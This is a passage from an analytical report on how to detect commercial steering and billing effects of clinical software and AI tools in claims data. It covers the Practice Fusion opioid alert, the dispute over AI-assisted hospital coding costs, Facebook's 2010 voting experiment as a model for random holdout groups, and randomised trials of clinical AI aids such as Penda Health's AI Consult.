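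Doctors who moved left most of their patients behind, so their results help separate these explanations. Among doctors who moved to a new city after 2019, the estimated increase in claims was 13.9%, significant only at the 10% level. Among those who moved to another state, it was 39.5%. That estimate is based on only 5,156 yearly records and is far above the main result, so chance or the kind of doctor who moves may explain much of it. The results for movers suggest habit more than patient demand, but they don't show how much of the increase each caused.

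Publicity might help break the habit. In states where people searched more for "Practice Fusion" on Google after the settlement, the long-term increase was about 9%, compared with 22% elsewhere. The searches may not have come from doctors, and the states could differ in many other ways. But most of the exposed doctors probably never heard that a drug company had paid for the alert, so they would have had no reason to reconsider their prescribing.

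### A blind scan and a targeted test

Li and Zhou knew which vendor, drugs and dates to examine. The settlement had made these public more than four years before they presented an early version of the study in 2024. Two illustrations with assumed numbers help show whether the same data could have exposed the alert without that knowledge.

Suppose first that an investigator had tested every product for an effect on every class of drug. Li and Zhou counted 190 outpatient health-record products before narrowing their sample. With 50 drug classes, there would be 190 × 50 = 9,500 tests. Correcting for that many raises the required t-statistic from 1.96 to about 4.55.

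| Kind of test | Number of tests | t-statistic required |
|---|---:|---:|
| Targeted: one vendor, one class of drugs | 1 | 1.96 |
| Blind scan: 190 products, 50 classes | 9,500 | 4.55 |

The estimates for 2016–2018, with t-statistics from 3.9 to 4.5, easily pass the targeted test but all fall short of the blind scan's threshold. The estimates for 2019–2021, with t-statistics from 4.8 to 5.7, would pass the blind scan. But by the time those data existed, the alert had long since ended and prosecutors had announced the settlement. With the Poisson regression, neither period's increase in claims would pass the blind scan.

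The scan must also group drugs into the right classes. Long-acting opioids made up only about 4% of the average doctor's opioid claims. If the investigator had put all opioids in one class, a 5.9% increase in the long-acting ones would have raised the total by about 0.25%, far too little to stand out.

A less strict scan could still have been useful. Among 9,500 tests of products with no effect, chance alone would produce fewer than one t-statistic as large as 3.9. An investigator looking for a shortlist rather than proof could have ranked the combinations and looked into the top few. Practice Fusion's long-acting opioids would probably have been among them. An investigator who then read the trade press would have learned that the company sold alerts to drug makers.

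That argument assumes that chance is the only source of error. For the other illustration, suppose that systematic error typically makes the two groups' claims differ by 5% for reasons unrelated to any alert. The standard error of the first estimate is about 1.5%. Combining the two, as in empirical calibration, gives:

5.9 / √(5² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.1

The test statistic falls from 3.9 to 1.1, which would not be significant even in a single targeted test. In a blind scan, errors of that size would also fill the top of the shortlist with products that don't steer. The 11.6% increase has a higher test statistic, about 2.1, but that is still well below the 4.55 needed for the scan.

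The 5% is an assumption and may be too pessimistic. Short-acting opioids, antibiotics and antipsychotics can serve as rough negative controls, and their estimates were all within 3.5% of zero. The 5.9% increase would remain significant in a targeted test if the typical systematic error were below about 2.6%. Three drug classes are too few to show whether the error was that small, but Medicare's data would allow the same comparison for many more.

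Even without systematic error, a study like this one would miss a much smaller effect. With a standard error of 1.5%, a targeted test has an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 4.2%. For the blind scan to have the same chance, the increase must be about 8.1%. The cautious estimate for a steered AI aid was a relative increase of 0.7%. If the data were equally noisy, a targeted test would need about 350,000 doctors in each group to detect it. Long-acting opioid claims are rare and vary a lot between doctors, so a study of a more common drug would need fewer.

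### The thirteen other sponsored alerts

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the civil settlement also covered thirteen other arrangements in which drug companies paid Practice Fusion for alerts intended to increase their sales. The department alleged that the companies helped choose the guidelines behind the alerts and the patients who triggered them, and in some cases wrote the alerts' text. Practice Fusion did not admit these allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

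As of early December 2026, no published evaluation of any of the thirteen has been found. The American Medical Association's *Pharmaceutical Advertising in Electronic Health Record Systems* (2021) found no studies of advertising in record systems and recommended that the government study its effects on prescribing. The lack of public detail is an obvious obstacle to evaluation. Crowell & Moring's *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification* contrasts the civil settlement with the criminal case, in which the company accepted a detailed statement of facts. The criminal case also required Practice Fusion to put the underlying documents online. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Public Repository of Documents Relating to Practice Fusion, Inc.'s Resolution of Conspiracy* (2020) announced more than 400 documents, but they concern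 the deal with Purdue.

Ozark Radio News' *Missouri and Other States Reach Settlement with Health Records Company* (2020), which carries a statement by Missouri's attorney general, reports a total of fourteen alert agreements between November 2013 and August 2017. It also reports that some of the alerts encouraged doctors to prescribe a specific drug or class of drugs, but does not name the drugs.

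Practice Fusion and its sponsors did publicise results from some programmes, although it is unclear whether any of these were among the thirteen. The vaccine maker Merck worked with the company on a reminder that appeared when a patient might be due for a vaccine. The American Medical Association describes a controlled test of this reminder with more than 20,000 clinicians, in which recorded vaccinations rose by 73%. An unnamed drug maker funded an alert that encouraged doctors to record patients' weight. Pharmaceutical Commerce reported that the number of patients who left with a weight management plan, which could include an anti-obesity drug, rose fivefold.

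These effects are many times larger than the 5.9% Li and Zhou found. One reason may be that the programmes counted things the alerts directly asked doctors to do or write down. A reminder can raise recorded vaccinations partly by getting doctors to record vaccines they would have given anyway. The results also came from companies that wanted to sell more alerts. Still, the vaccine test shows that Practice Fusion could run a controlled experiment on its own users when it wanted to.

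If the government or Practice Fusion published the drug and the dates for each of the fourteen alerts, an outsider could test them with the same public data that Li and Zhou used. After correcting for fourteen tests, an estimate would need a t-statistic of only about 2.9 to be significant. The opioid estimates from the main model would all meet that threshold, but the Poisson estimates for claims, at 2.3 and 2.7, would not. The earliest alerts would be the hardest to test, because Medicare's public data on individual prescribers begin in 2013 and cover only a year or so before those alerts appeared.

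## AI-assisted hospital coding and the dispute over its cost

In 2026, US insurers searched their own claims for the effects of AI tools that help hospitals write notes and choose billing codes, because they suspected that the tools were costing them money. This search was deliberate, whereas Practice Fusion's alert came to light by chance. It is the clearest attempt so far to find an effect of AI in administrative data. It raises much the same problems of method as a search for steering, though it is not quite one, since a tilt towards better-paid codes serves the hospital that uses the tool. The dispute mixes the claims that coding changed, that AI caused the change, and that the added codes were improper. The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the other two.

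### How a diagnosis code changes a payment

Insurers usually pay a US hospital a fixed amount for each inpatient stay. The amount depends on the stay's diagnosis-related group (DRG), which reflects the main reason for the admission and, for many conditions, whether the patient also had complications or other illnesses. These secondary diagnoses can move the stay into a higher-paid tier because sicker patients usually cost more to treat.

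Suppose an insurer pays $8,000 for an uncomplicated birth and $10,000 for one with a complication. If the hospital adds the code for acute posthaemorrhagic anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding, it receives the extra $2,000 regardless of what the staff did about the anaemia.

*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) describes how two kinds of AI tool can add such codes. An AI scribe, or ambient scribe, tends to write longer and more specific notes than typed ones. Coding software then scans the note, the laboratory results and the patient's list of known problems, and proposes further diagnoses the hospital could bill. Human coders have long done this search by hand, but software can check every result in every record. According to an insurers' analysis quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield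 Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), some diagnoses may be based on a single laboratory value, which makes them easy for software to find.

Payment for an outpatient visit depends on its level, from 1 to 5, and a more detailed note can justify a higher level. Riverside Health, a hospital system, found that its coding intensity (the use of codes that bring higher payments) rose with an AI scribe. In Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, Riverside attributes the rise to billing for discussions that clinicians used to forget when they wrote their notes from memory.

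### The rise in coded complexity

Wennberg and colleagues wrote their study for Blue Health Intelligence, the data analytics partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers. They used hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025, from plans with about 62 million members. They kept only conditions for which the DRG has more than one tier, and measured the share of stays in a higher tier. This share rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the 10% of hospitals where it grew most, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the other hospitals.

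Blue Cross published a follow-up in September 2026, covering claims up to the end of 2025. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% in three years and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33%.

Outpatient coding has moved the same way. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* follows six large health systems from 2018 to 2024, using claims from all types of insurer. The share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. By 2024, one system billed 80% of new patients' visits at these levels.

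Hospitals hardly dispute that coding has changed. *Administrative AI* (2026), from the nonprofit Peterson Health Technology Institute, summarises a workshop the institute held for hospitals, insurers, technology companies and federal agencies. Axios reports that insurers and providers in the institute's working group agreed that coding intensity had increased.

The cost is harder to establish. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* puts it at about $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care, and words both figures cautiously, as sums that "may be" linked to AI or aggressive coding. For inpatient care, Wennberg and colleagues compared the actual cost of stays in 2024–2025 with the cost if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level. In simplified form:

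extra spending = number of stays × rise in complex share × extra payment per complex stay

With 1,000 stays, a rise from 50% to 55% and an extra payment of $2,000, the result is $100,000. This method excludes price increases but counts every cause of the rise, including sicker patients and better record-keeping. The inpatient figure therefore estimates what the whole change in complexity cost. Wennberg and colleagues analysed only inpatient claims, so their study gives no basis for the larger outpatient figure.

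The period these figures cover is also unclear. The Blue Cross summary introduces them with a remark about 2024, while HFMA, an association of healthcare finance professionals, describes the combined $2.3 billion as spending over three years. The September estimate is $942 million for 2024 and 2025 together, compared with 2023, of which $653 million came from secondary diagnoses. This estimate overlaps with the March one, so the two cannot be added.

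### Treatment as a check on diagnosis

To test whether hospitals were simply treating sicker patients, Wennberg and colleagues looked at births. A woman with severe anaemia after heavy bleeding often needs a blood transfusion, which has its own billing codes. Rereading a record can't increase the number of transfusions a hospital gives. If more women were bleeding heavily, diagnoses of severe anaemia and transfusions should both rise.

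The table splits hospitals by whether the share of births with an anaemia diagnosis grew by more than 30%. The last column shows the number of transfusions per diagnosis.

| Hospitals and period | Births with anaemia diagnosis | Births with transfusion | Transfusions per 100 diagnoses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High growth, spring 2022 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 20 |
| High growth, early 2025 | 12.3% | 1.2% | 10 |
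| Others, spring 2022 | 7.9% | 1.1% | 14 |
| Others, early 2025 | 8.2% | 1.1% | 13 |

At the high-growth hospitals, diagnoses tripled but transfusions rose by half. If the number of severe cases had tripled, the transfusion rate should have reached about 2.5%. Blue Cross reports a similar mismatch after bowel surgery, where anaemia diagnoses increased but transfusions did not.

The hospitals' main defence, set out in the American Hospital Association's August 2026 fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity*, is that their patients are sicker because the population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler care has moved to outpatient settings. These trends may explain part of the national rise in complexity. But they have little to do with childbirth, and they cannot easily explain why anaemia diagnoses tripled at some hospitals in under three years while barely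 changing at others.

The association also cites the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick patients are, which rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. Analysts calculate that index from the DRGs on hospitals' bills, so it would have risen even if nothing but the coding had changed.

But transfusions are a crude check. Milder anaemia may need only iron or observation, neither of which Wennberg and colleagues counted. In 2022, the high-growth hospitals had more transfusions per diagnosis than the others, perhaps because they were recording only their worst cases. If they then began recording milder cases too, diagnoses would rise without a matching rise in transfusions, even if every diagnosis was true. The check can therefore distinguish sicker patients from changed coding, but not false codes from true ones that hospitals used to leave out.

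Wennberg and colleagues also applied it to only one diagnosis, anaemia. They estimate that the extra anaemia codes cost $22 million, about 3% of the $663 million. Their study gives the $22 million as the cost over its whole period, whereas the Blue Cross summary gives it as the cost in one year. For most of the other complex stays in the March estimate, nobody has published a comparison of diagnoses with treatment.

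### Whether AI caused the change

Since claims do not record the use of AI, each study had to find out about it in some other way.

| Study | Evidence that hospitals used AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wennberg and colleagues, March 2026 | Press releases and national surveys | Hospitals whose coding grew less |
| Blue Cross follow-up, September 2026 | Spread of AI coding tools to over 60% of hospital systems | Claims from 2023 |
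| Trilliant Health | Public announcements by the six systems | None |

Wennberg and colleagues had a comparison group, but they sorted hospitals by how much their coding had grown, not by whether they used AI. This guarantees that one group will show large growth, even if AI has no effect. The comparison shows that coding rose more at some hospitals than at others. To show that AI was responsible, they would have had to group hospitals by which software they used and when they started using it, much as the Oxford researchers grouped English practices by record system.

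Blue Cross offers one such comparison. After one hospital announced a switch to AI, its complexity rating rose by 6.7%, compared with 0.9% at other hospitals in the same state. Blue Cross does not explain why it chose this hospital, and a single example could easily be unusual. It also says that other hospitals followed the same pattern as known AI users. Treating that pattern as evidence that those hospitals used AI would be circular, because AI use is the proposed explanation for the pattern.

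Announcements are a poor measure of exposure. One hospital may announce a trial involving a few doctors, while another may install the same software without telling the press. Comparison groups are also becoming scarce. The Peterson Health Technology Institute cites a survey of large health systems in which all had adopted AI tools for clinical documentation.

Trilliant Health's study is weaker evidence about AI, as its authors partly acknowledge. It covers the years from 2018, but hospitals mostly adopted ambient scribes towards the end of that period. Coding rules also changed in 2021, basing a visit's level on the difficulty of the medical decisions or the total time, and giving less weight to the history and physical examination. Trilliant's earlier research found that the share of visits to doctors' offices across the US billed under the level 4 code for established patients also rose,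 from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. That 6.5-point rise is not far below the 7 to 12 points at the six systems, although the six systems' figures also include level 5 and another year.

High-severity inpatient billing was already rising before these tools. Wennberg and colleagues cite studies that found increases from 2012 to 2016 and from 2014 to 2019. An analyst who attributes all growth since 2022 to AI would wrongly include any continuation of that earlier trend.

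Hospitals and software companies have better information, since they know when a tool was switched on. Wennberg and colleagues collected vendors' marketing claims, including that coding software brought the University of Arkansas's hospital $5.3 million in new revenue a year and that coding complexity rose by 4% at John Muir Health. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports that one health system earned $1,004 more per provider each month. Vendors publicise their most successful customers. Advisory Board (2026) cites a University of California, San Francisco, study that found a gain of roughly $3,000 per physician a year, about a quarter of that rate. Some of that money may come from doctors having time to see more patients rather than from higher codes.

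Advisory Board also quotes Caroline Pearson, the Peterson institute's executive director, as saying that investors, insurers and providers privately agree that scribes increase coding intensity. The American Hospital Association publicly calls that claim unsubstantiated. The private agreement and the vendors' marketing make it likely that AI caused some of the increase, but no study has shown how much. Luke Chalker, who oversees data science at the Blue Cross association, told CNBC that several factors were involved, according to Bot Mutiny. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health is leading a nationwide study of ambient scribes and health spending that may give a better estimate.

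### Whether the added codes were improper

Upcoding means billing for a more serious condition or service than the facts justify. Companies that make billing tools reply that they are correcting years of incomplete records (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Trilliant Health says doctors may have billed too little in the past because their notes were incomplete or because they feared prosecution under the False Claims Act, the law against false bills to the US government.

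The anaemia figures are partly consistent with this. The high-growth hospitals started at 4.0%, about half the rate of the others, and rose 8.3 points to 12.3%. Catching up with the others' 8.2% would account for 4.2 points of that rise, but they ended 50% above the others' rate. Either they were now recording too much anaemia or the other hospitals were still recording too little, and claims data cannot show which.

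One Blue Cross plan checked patients' charts at a hospital system that was among the largest outliers in the country. The share of the system's maternity admissions with the anaemia code had risen from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. With an obstetrician's help, the plan found that less than 20% of the cases it reviewed met the clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, the code was justified in fewer than 4.7% of maternity admissions (20% of 23.5%). The system could have missed some diagnoses in 2022, but most of the added codes would still have been wrong.

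This audit is the best evidence of improper coding in the dispute, but the plan pays that hospital's bills and picked an extreme case. Wennberg and colleagues do not give the number of charts or the exact criteria. The plan reports no audit of charts from before the increase, so the human coders of 2022 may have been wrong just as often. The plan also does not say whether software proposed the codes.

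In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), Razia Hashmi, the Blue Cross association's vice president of clinical affairs, concedes that there may be "an element of correct coding" but considers upcoding with the help of technology more likely. Trilliant Health considers fraud unlikely, because it would require a conspiracy between software companies or among doctors at unrelated hospitals. That argument does not exclude honest error, because many hospitals could unintentionally submit unjustified codes if their software is too quick to suggest anaemia.

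Trilliant also points out that AI scribes create a digital record of each visit, so an auditor could compare what the doctor and patient said with what the hospital billed. Digital Health Insights agrees that distinguishing real from inflated complexity requires reviewing individual charts. Auditors can at least use claims data to choose which hospitals and diagnoses to start with.

Accurate codes can also raise costs. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate but that some do not affect the patient's care. If insurers and hospitals agreed on prices when hospitals recorded fewer complications, more complete coding raises total payments without anyone receiving more treatment. The Peterson institute therefore expects AI coding to increase spending even if every code is correct.

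The institute returned to the subject in October 2026 with a report, *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*. *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026) describes the report as a plan for changing evidence standards, insurance coverage, payment and the delivery of care. *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026) summarises the report's argument that billing tools have spread faster than clinical ones because they earn money for whoever adopts them, and that without intervention AI will make US healthcare more expensive. If the report is right, auditing codes one by one would not solve the cost problem.

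### Who has a reason to look

Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Insurers pay for the extra codes and can use studies like these to justify paying less. In October 2025, the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering many visit claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. Hospitals receive the extra revenue, and software companies cite that revenue to sell their products. Trilliant Health sells analytics to the healthcare industry. The Peterson institute neither sends nor pays medical bills, but its account of billing relies partly on what the interested parties said at its workshop.

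These interests also affect which errors are found. The American Hospital Association points out that insurers benefit from extra diagnoses in Medicare Advantage, the programme in which the government pays private plans more for sicker members. It cites an estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to those plans. An insurer has a much stronger reason to search hospital bills for unjustified diagnoses than to search its own submissions.

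The organisations that lose money from AI-assisted hospital coding also hold the data. *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of health plans surveyed by the accounting firm PwC named providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three trends raising costs. *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Mehmet Oz, who runs the agency in charge of Medicare and Medicaid, warned that AI will "turbocharge" medical billing in the short term.

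A small shift in prescribing from one drug to another would attract far less attention. The cautious estimate from the advertising test was a shift of 0.25 percentage points, while anaemia diagnoses at the high-growth hospitals rose by 8.3 points, about 33 times as much. An analyst using the earlier formula and ignoring clustering would need about 170 births from each period to detect the rise in anaemia codes, compared with 560,000 prescriptions per group to detect the shift between drugs.

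The difference in cost is even larger. If 5 million people a year again receive a first prescription for high blood pressure, a tilt of 0.25 percentage points would move about 12,500 of them to drug A. If drug A cost $100 more per patient each year, the tilt would add $1.25 million to a year's spending, divided among all the country's insurers. The September estimate for hospital coding is about $470 million a year for the Blue Cross companies alone. If the drugs cost the same, insurers would have no financial reason to investigate, even if drug A suited some patients less well.

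The makers of drugs B and C would have a better reason, since they would lose those 12,500 patients. Drug companies already buy pharmacy data to track their sales, but these makers would see only a slightly smaller market share, which they might attribute to a rival's price or sales force.

An investigator studying drug choice would also lack the check that made the anaemia codes look suspicious. Anaemia diagnoses and transfusions are recorded separately and should rise together, so a rise in only one stands out. But if an AI aid nudges a doctor from drug B to drug A, the patient's records look the same as if the doctor had preferred drug A all along. A mismatch would appear only if the aid supplied a false reason for the choice, for instance by prompting doctors to record that patients could not tolerate drug B.

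## Facebook's 2010 voting message and the value of a random control group

Insurers could not say how much of the rise in hospital coding came from AI, because nobody had assigned the AI tools to hospitals at random. In 2010, Facebook used a random comparison to measure an effect not much larger than the cautious estimate of steering. On November 2, the day of the US congressional elections, it showed about 60 million adult users a message encouraging them to vote. The message linked to local polling places and had an "I Voted" button, with pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it.

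*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes two comparison groups that Facebook chose at random, each about 1% of users. The first group, of 611,044 people, saw the message without the friends' pictures. The second, a control group of 613,096, saw no message.

The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records because people can click "I Voted" without having voted. These records show whether a person voted but not for whom. The message with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with no message (standard error 0.17, 95% confidence interval about 0.06 to 0.72). The message without pictures had an estimated effect of 0.00 percentage points (standard error 0.28).

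### Why 61 million users gave an uncertain answer

When two groups differ in size, the standard error of the difference between them is:

√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the turnout and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. If the researchers matched the same proportion of each group to voting records, they had records for about 6.2 million people who saw the full message but only 63,000 in the control group. If 74% of them voted, as in a later version of the experiment, chance variation in the control group contributes 0.175 percentage points to the standard error and variation in the message group contributes 0.018. Combined, they give 0.176, close to the published 0.17. Showing the message to another 60 million people would barely have reduced the standard error.

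The table shows what a larger control group would have achieved with the same 6.3 million matched users.

| Users in control group | Matched users in control group | Standard error (points) | Effect detectable with 80% probability (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 63,000 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 630,000 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 3.15 million | 0.035 | 0.10 |

Two equal groups of about 125,000 matched users would have been as precise as the real experiment. Bond and colleagues found an effect of 0.39 points, which is less than the 0.49 points their design could reliably detect. Experiments with low power tend to overestimate the effects they detect, so the true effect may have been smaller.

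*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. Facebook again kept the control group small so that most users would have the same experience on election day. Among matched users, turnout was 74.08% in the group of 14.5 million eligible for both a banner and posts about friends voting, and 73.91% in the group of 150,139 eligible for neither. The 0.17-point difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.40). When the researchers accounted for whether each person had voted in 2010, the estimate became 0.24 points (0.03 to 0.44), which was significant.

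When assignment is random, such an adjustment is legitimate because it mainly removes noise. But an analyst who tries several adjustments and keeps the best one gets extra chances of a significant result, so it is safer to choose the adjustment before seeing the data.

### The comparison without random assignment

Without a random control group, the researchers could have compared turnout before and after the message. In congressional election years, turnout among Americans of voting age was 36.3% (2002), 37.2% (2006) and 37.8% (2010). Bond and colleagues estimate that the message added 0.14 points in 2010, including its effect on users' friends. Turnout had risen by 0.9 points between the two previous elections for other reasons, so nobody could have distinguished a 0.14-point effect from the trend.

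Comparing people who used Facebook on election day with people who did not would have been no better, because the two groups differ in age and probably in their interest in politics. The same problem arose in the 2012 experiment, even though Facebook assigned people to groups at random. Facebook also sent phone notifications to some people in the banner group, which led some of them to log in when they otherwise would not have. As a result, among people who logged in, those assigned the banner differed in age from those who were not. Jones and colleagues solved this by comparing everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they logged in. In a trial of an AI aid, the analyst should likewise compare all the doctors who were offered it with all those who were not.

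Friends' behaviour is also hard to interpret. If people whose friends vote are more likely to vote, they may be influencing each other or may have chosen friends like themselves. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* explains that these possibilities are difficult to separate in observational studies but not in experiments.

Doctors who volunteer for AI tools differ from their colleagues too. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a study of an AI scribe in which 72.7% of the clinicians who opted in were women, compared with 60.9% of the others. Those who opted in also had more patients (691 compared with 544). An analyst can adjust for sex and number of patients, but not for an unrecorded trait such as eagerness to try new drugs. Random assignment balances both recorded and unrecorded traits, apart from chance differences.

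### A trial design for advisory AI

The operator of an AI aid could create the same kind of comparison with a holdout group, a random set of doctors who don't receive a feature. To isolate steering, the operator should give every doctor the aid and withhold only the suspected cause, such as advertisements, from the holdout group. Any difference in drug A's share must then come from the advertisements or from chance. If the holdout group had no aid at all, drug A's share might be higher among the other doctors simply because the aid told them about a good new trial. Random assignment largely removes the systematic error that made millions of extra records useless in earlier examples, so more records would help detect steering.

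An operator cannot turn off a preference built into the model itself for a random control group, as Facebook could withhold its voting message. The operator could randomly assign doctors to two different models, but this would show only that the models led to different prescriptions, not which one was slanted.

OpenEvidence had about 700,000 monthly users in June 2026. Under the earlier assumptions of a 0.25-point shift, 100 relevant prescriptions per doctor and some clustering, a trial with equal groups would need about 33,000 doctors in each. If nearly everyone sees the advertisements, the holdout group needs only about half as many, or 17,000. A 1% holdout would contain 7,000 clinicians, which is too few, but a 3% holdout would contain 21,000. In practice the company would need a larger holdout, since many users rarely prescribe drugs for any one condition.

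An operator that doesn't want to withhold a feature permanently can stagger its release, choosing at random who gets it first. Consultant360 describes a 24-week trial in which researchers randomly assigned 66 practitioners to one of three sequences of AI scribe use. In a staggered release, the analyst compares people who already have the tool with people still waiting for it in the same month, so a price cut or a new guideline affects both groups. The comparison ends once everyone has the tool, which could be too soon to detect a slow effect, such as the gap between Practice Fusion's users and other doctors, which took years to reach its full size.

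Random assignment removes confounding, but the analyst still needs to know what each doctor saw. Exposure logs record this. Without them, the analyst would have to guess from a doctor's age or hospital, and would need several times as many prescriptions to make up for the wrong guesses.

The logs are even more useful if the software also runs silently in the holdout group and records which advertisement it would have shown. The analyst can then leave out decisions for which the software had no advertisement to show, which greatly reduces the number of prescriptions needed. The comparison stays fair because the same rule selects the decisions in both groups.

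The investigators should also choose the outcome in advance, such as the share of prescriptions that are for the drug the advertisement promoted or would have promoted. This outcome combines every advertised drug into a single test, which avoids the stricter threshold that a scan of many drugs and aids requires.

Finally, an independent body should receive the logs from the operator and the prescriptions from insurers or pharmacies, join them, and publish the result, whatever it is. Practice Fusion and Purdue left out the prescriptions when they published results for the opioid alert.

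This design can miss an effect that spreads between doctors. Nearly all the friends of Facebook's control group saw the voting message, and Bond and colleagues estimate that each close friend who saw it raised a user's chance of voting by 0.22 percentage points. They attribute about 60,000 extra votes to the message's direct effect and 280,000 to its spread between friends. If doctors copy colleagues who see an advertisement, prescriptions in the holdout group will also shift, and the measured difference will be too small. Assigning whole clinics instead of individual doctors reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

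### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has come close to this design. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes and plans for errors. Clinicians had to request advice from the 2024 version, but the one Penda introduced in January 2025 checks every visit automatically and displays a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

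*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to receive AI Consult and ran the tool for the rest without showing them its output. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, then rated a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

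The logs, unlike the ratings, could show whether clinicians acted on the alerts. In the first weeks, red alerts went unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits by clinicians with the tool, almost as often as in visits by colleagues for whom it ran silently. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and told each one how they ranked against their peers. Their rate fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%. How far clinicians follow an AI therefore depends on their managers as well as on the advice, and a slanted alert would have had more influence after the coaching than before.

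These clinicians also learned to avoid alerts. In the group that could see the alerts, the share of visits whose first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. This is good for patients but makes silent logs harder to use. The tool changes what one group writes before the check, so an analyst who compares only the visits with alerts will gradually be comparing different kinds of visit. A log of advertisements would have the same weakness if seeing earlier advertisements changed the questions doctors asked.

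The study could not have revealed a tilt between acceptable drugs, because the physicians rated errors, and switching from one suitable drug to another is not an error. Reanalysing the prescriptions could reveal only a large tilt. Even if every visit had involved the same choice of drug, with a starting share of 35% and the clustering assumed earlier, the study could have reliably detected only a shift of about six points or more. If an automatic tool had the average tilt from the advertising test and clinicians followed its advice 10% of the time, the shift would be about 1.3 points.

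OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits and took part in the analysis. The trial mentioned earlier that found no significant difference in treatment failure, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), also tested AI Consult but was more independent. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

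In the second trial, 76% of patients with a fever whose clinicians had the tool received antibiotics, compared with 79% of the others, and correct use of antibiotics did not differ significantly. But across all patients, spending on antibiotics averaged $3.85 per patient without the tool and was $0.15 lower with it (95% confidence interval $0.04 to $0.25). The researchers suggest that clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics while prescribing appropriately about as often, which would be a shift between acceptable options. However, they decided on this comparison after the trial and examined several categories of medicine without correcting for multiple tests, so chance could explain the difference in spending.

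### Other trials of deployed tools

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, compared the care plans that health workers at two clinics in Nigeria wrote for each patient before and after they received an AI model's advice. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians who examined the same patients at the clinic saw little or no improvement.

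With this design, an analyst could detect a tilt efficiently by counting switches towards drug A and away from it. If 1,000 plans switched and both directions were equally likely, the number of switches towards A would usually fall between about 470 and 530, so 550 would stand out. But a good reason to prefer A could produce the same imbalance. Health workers who know that advice is coming may also put less thought into the first plan.

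*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) also used randomisation, assigning 238 physicians from 14 specialties to one of two competing AI scribes or to neither. Comparing the two products would suit a search for steering, because both groups use AI and only the vendor differs. But scribes mainly write notes, and 238 physicians are far too few to detect a small shift in prescribing.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a general difficulty in choosing which outcomes to measure in such trials. Some outcomes are easy to attribute to the AI, while others, such as deaths, matter more to patients but have many other causes. For steering, the choice of drug is a good outcome to measure because it follows directly from the advice.

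The closest model for a test of steering is a 2021 trial at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, that did not involve AI. Ying, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) analysed it in *Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tool Availability and Prescription Medication Fill Rates*. The hospital system's software told doctors when a patient could pay less for a clinically equivalent drug, a larger supply or a mail-order prescription. The system randomly assigned 198 practices either to see these suggestions or to a control group, where the software ran in the background without showing them. An earlier report on the trial had found that patients paid less when doctors saw the suggestions, so this kind of trial can detect deliberate steering between equivalent options.

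Ying and colleagues linked the orders to pharmacy records to see whether patients collected their medicines. Overall, the collection rate was 1.2 percentage points higher with the suggestions, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.3 to 3.7). As a negative control, the researchers checked orders for which the software had no suggestion and found no significant difference either.

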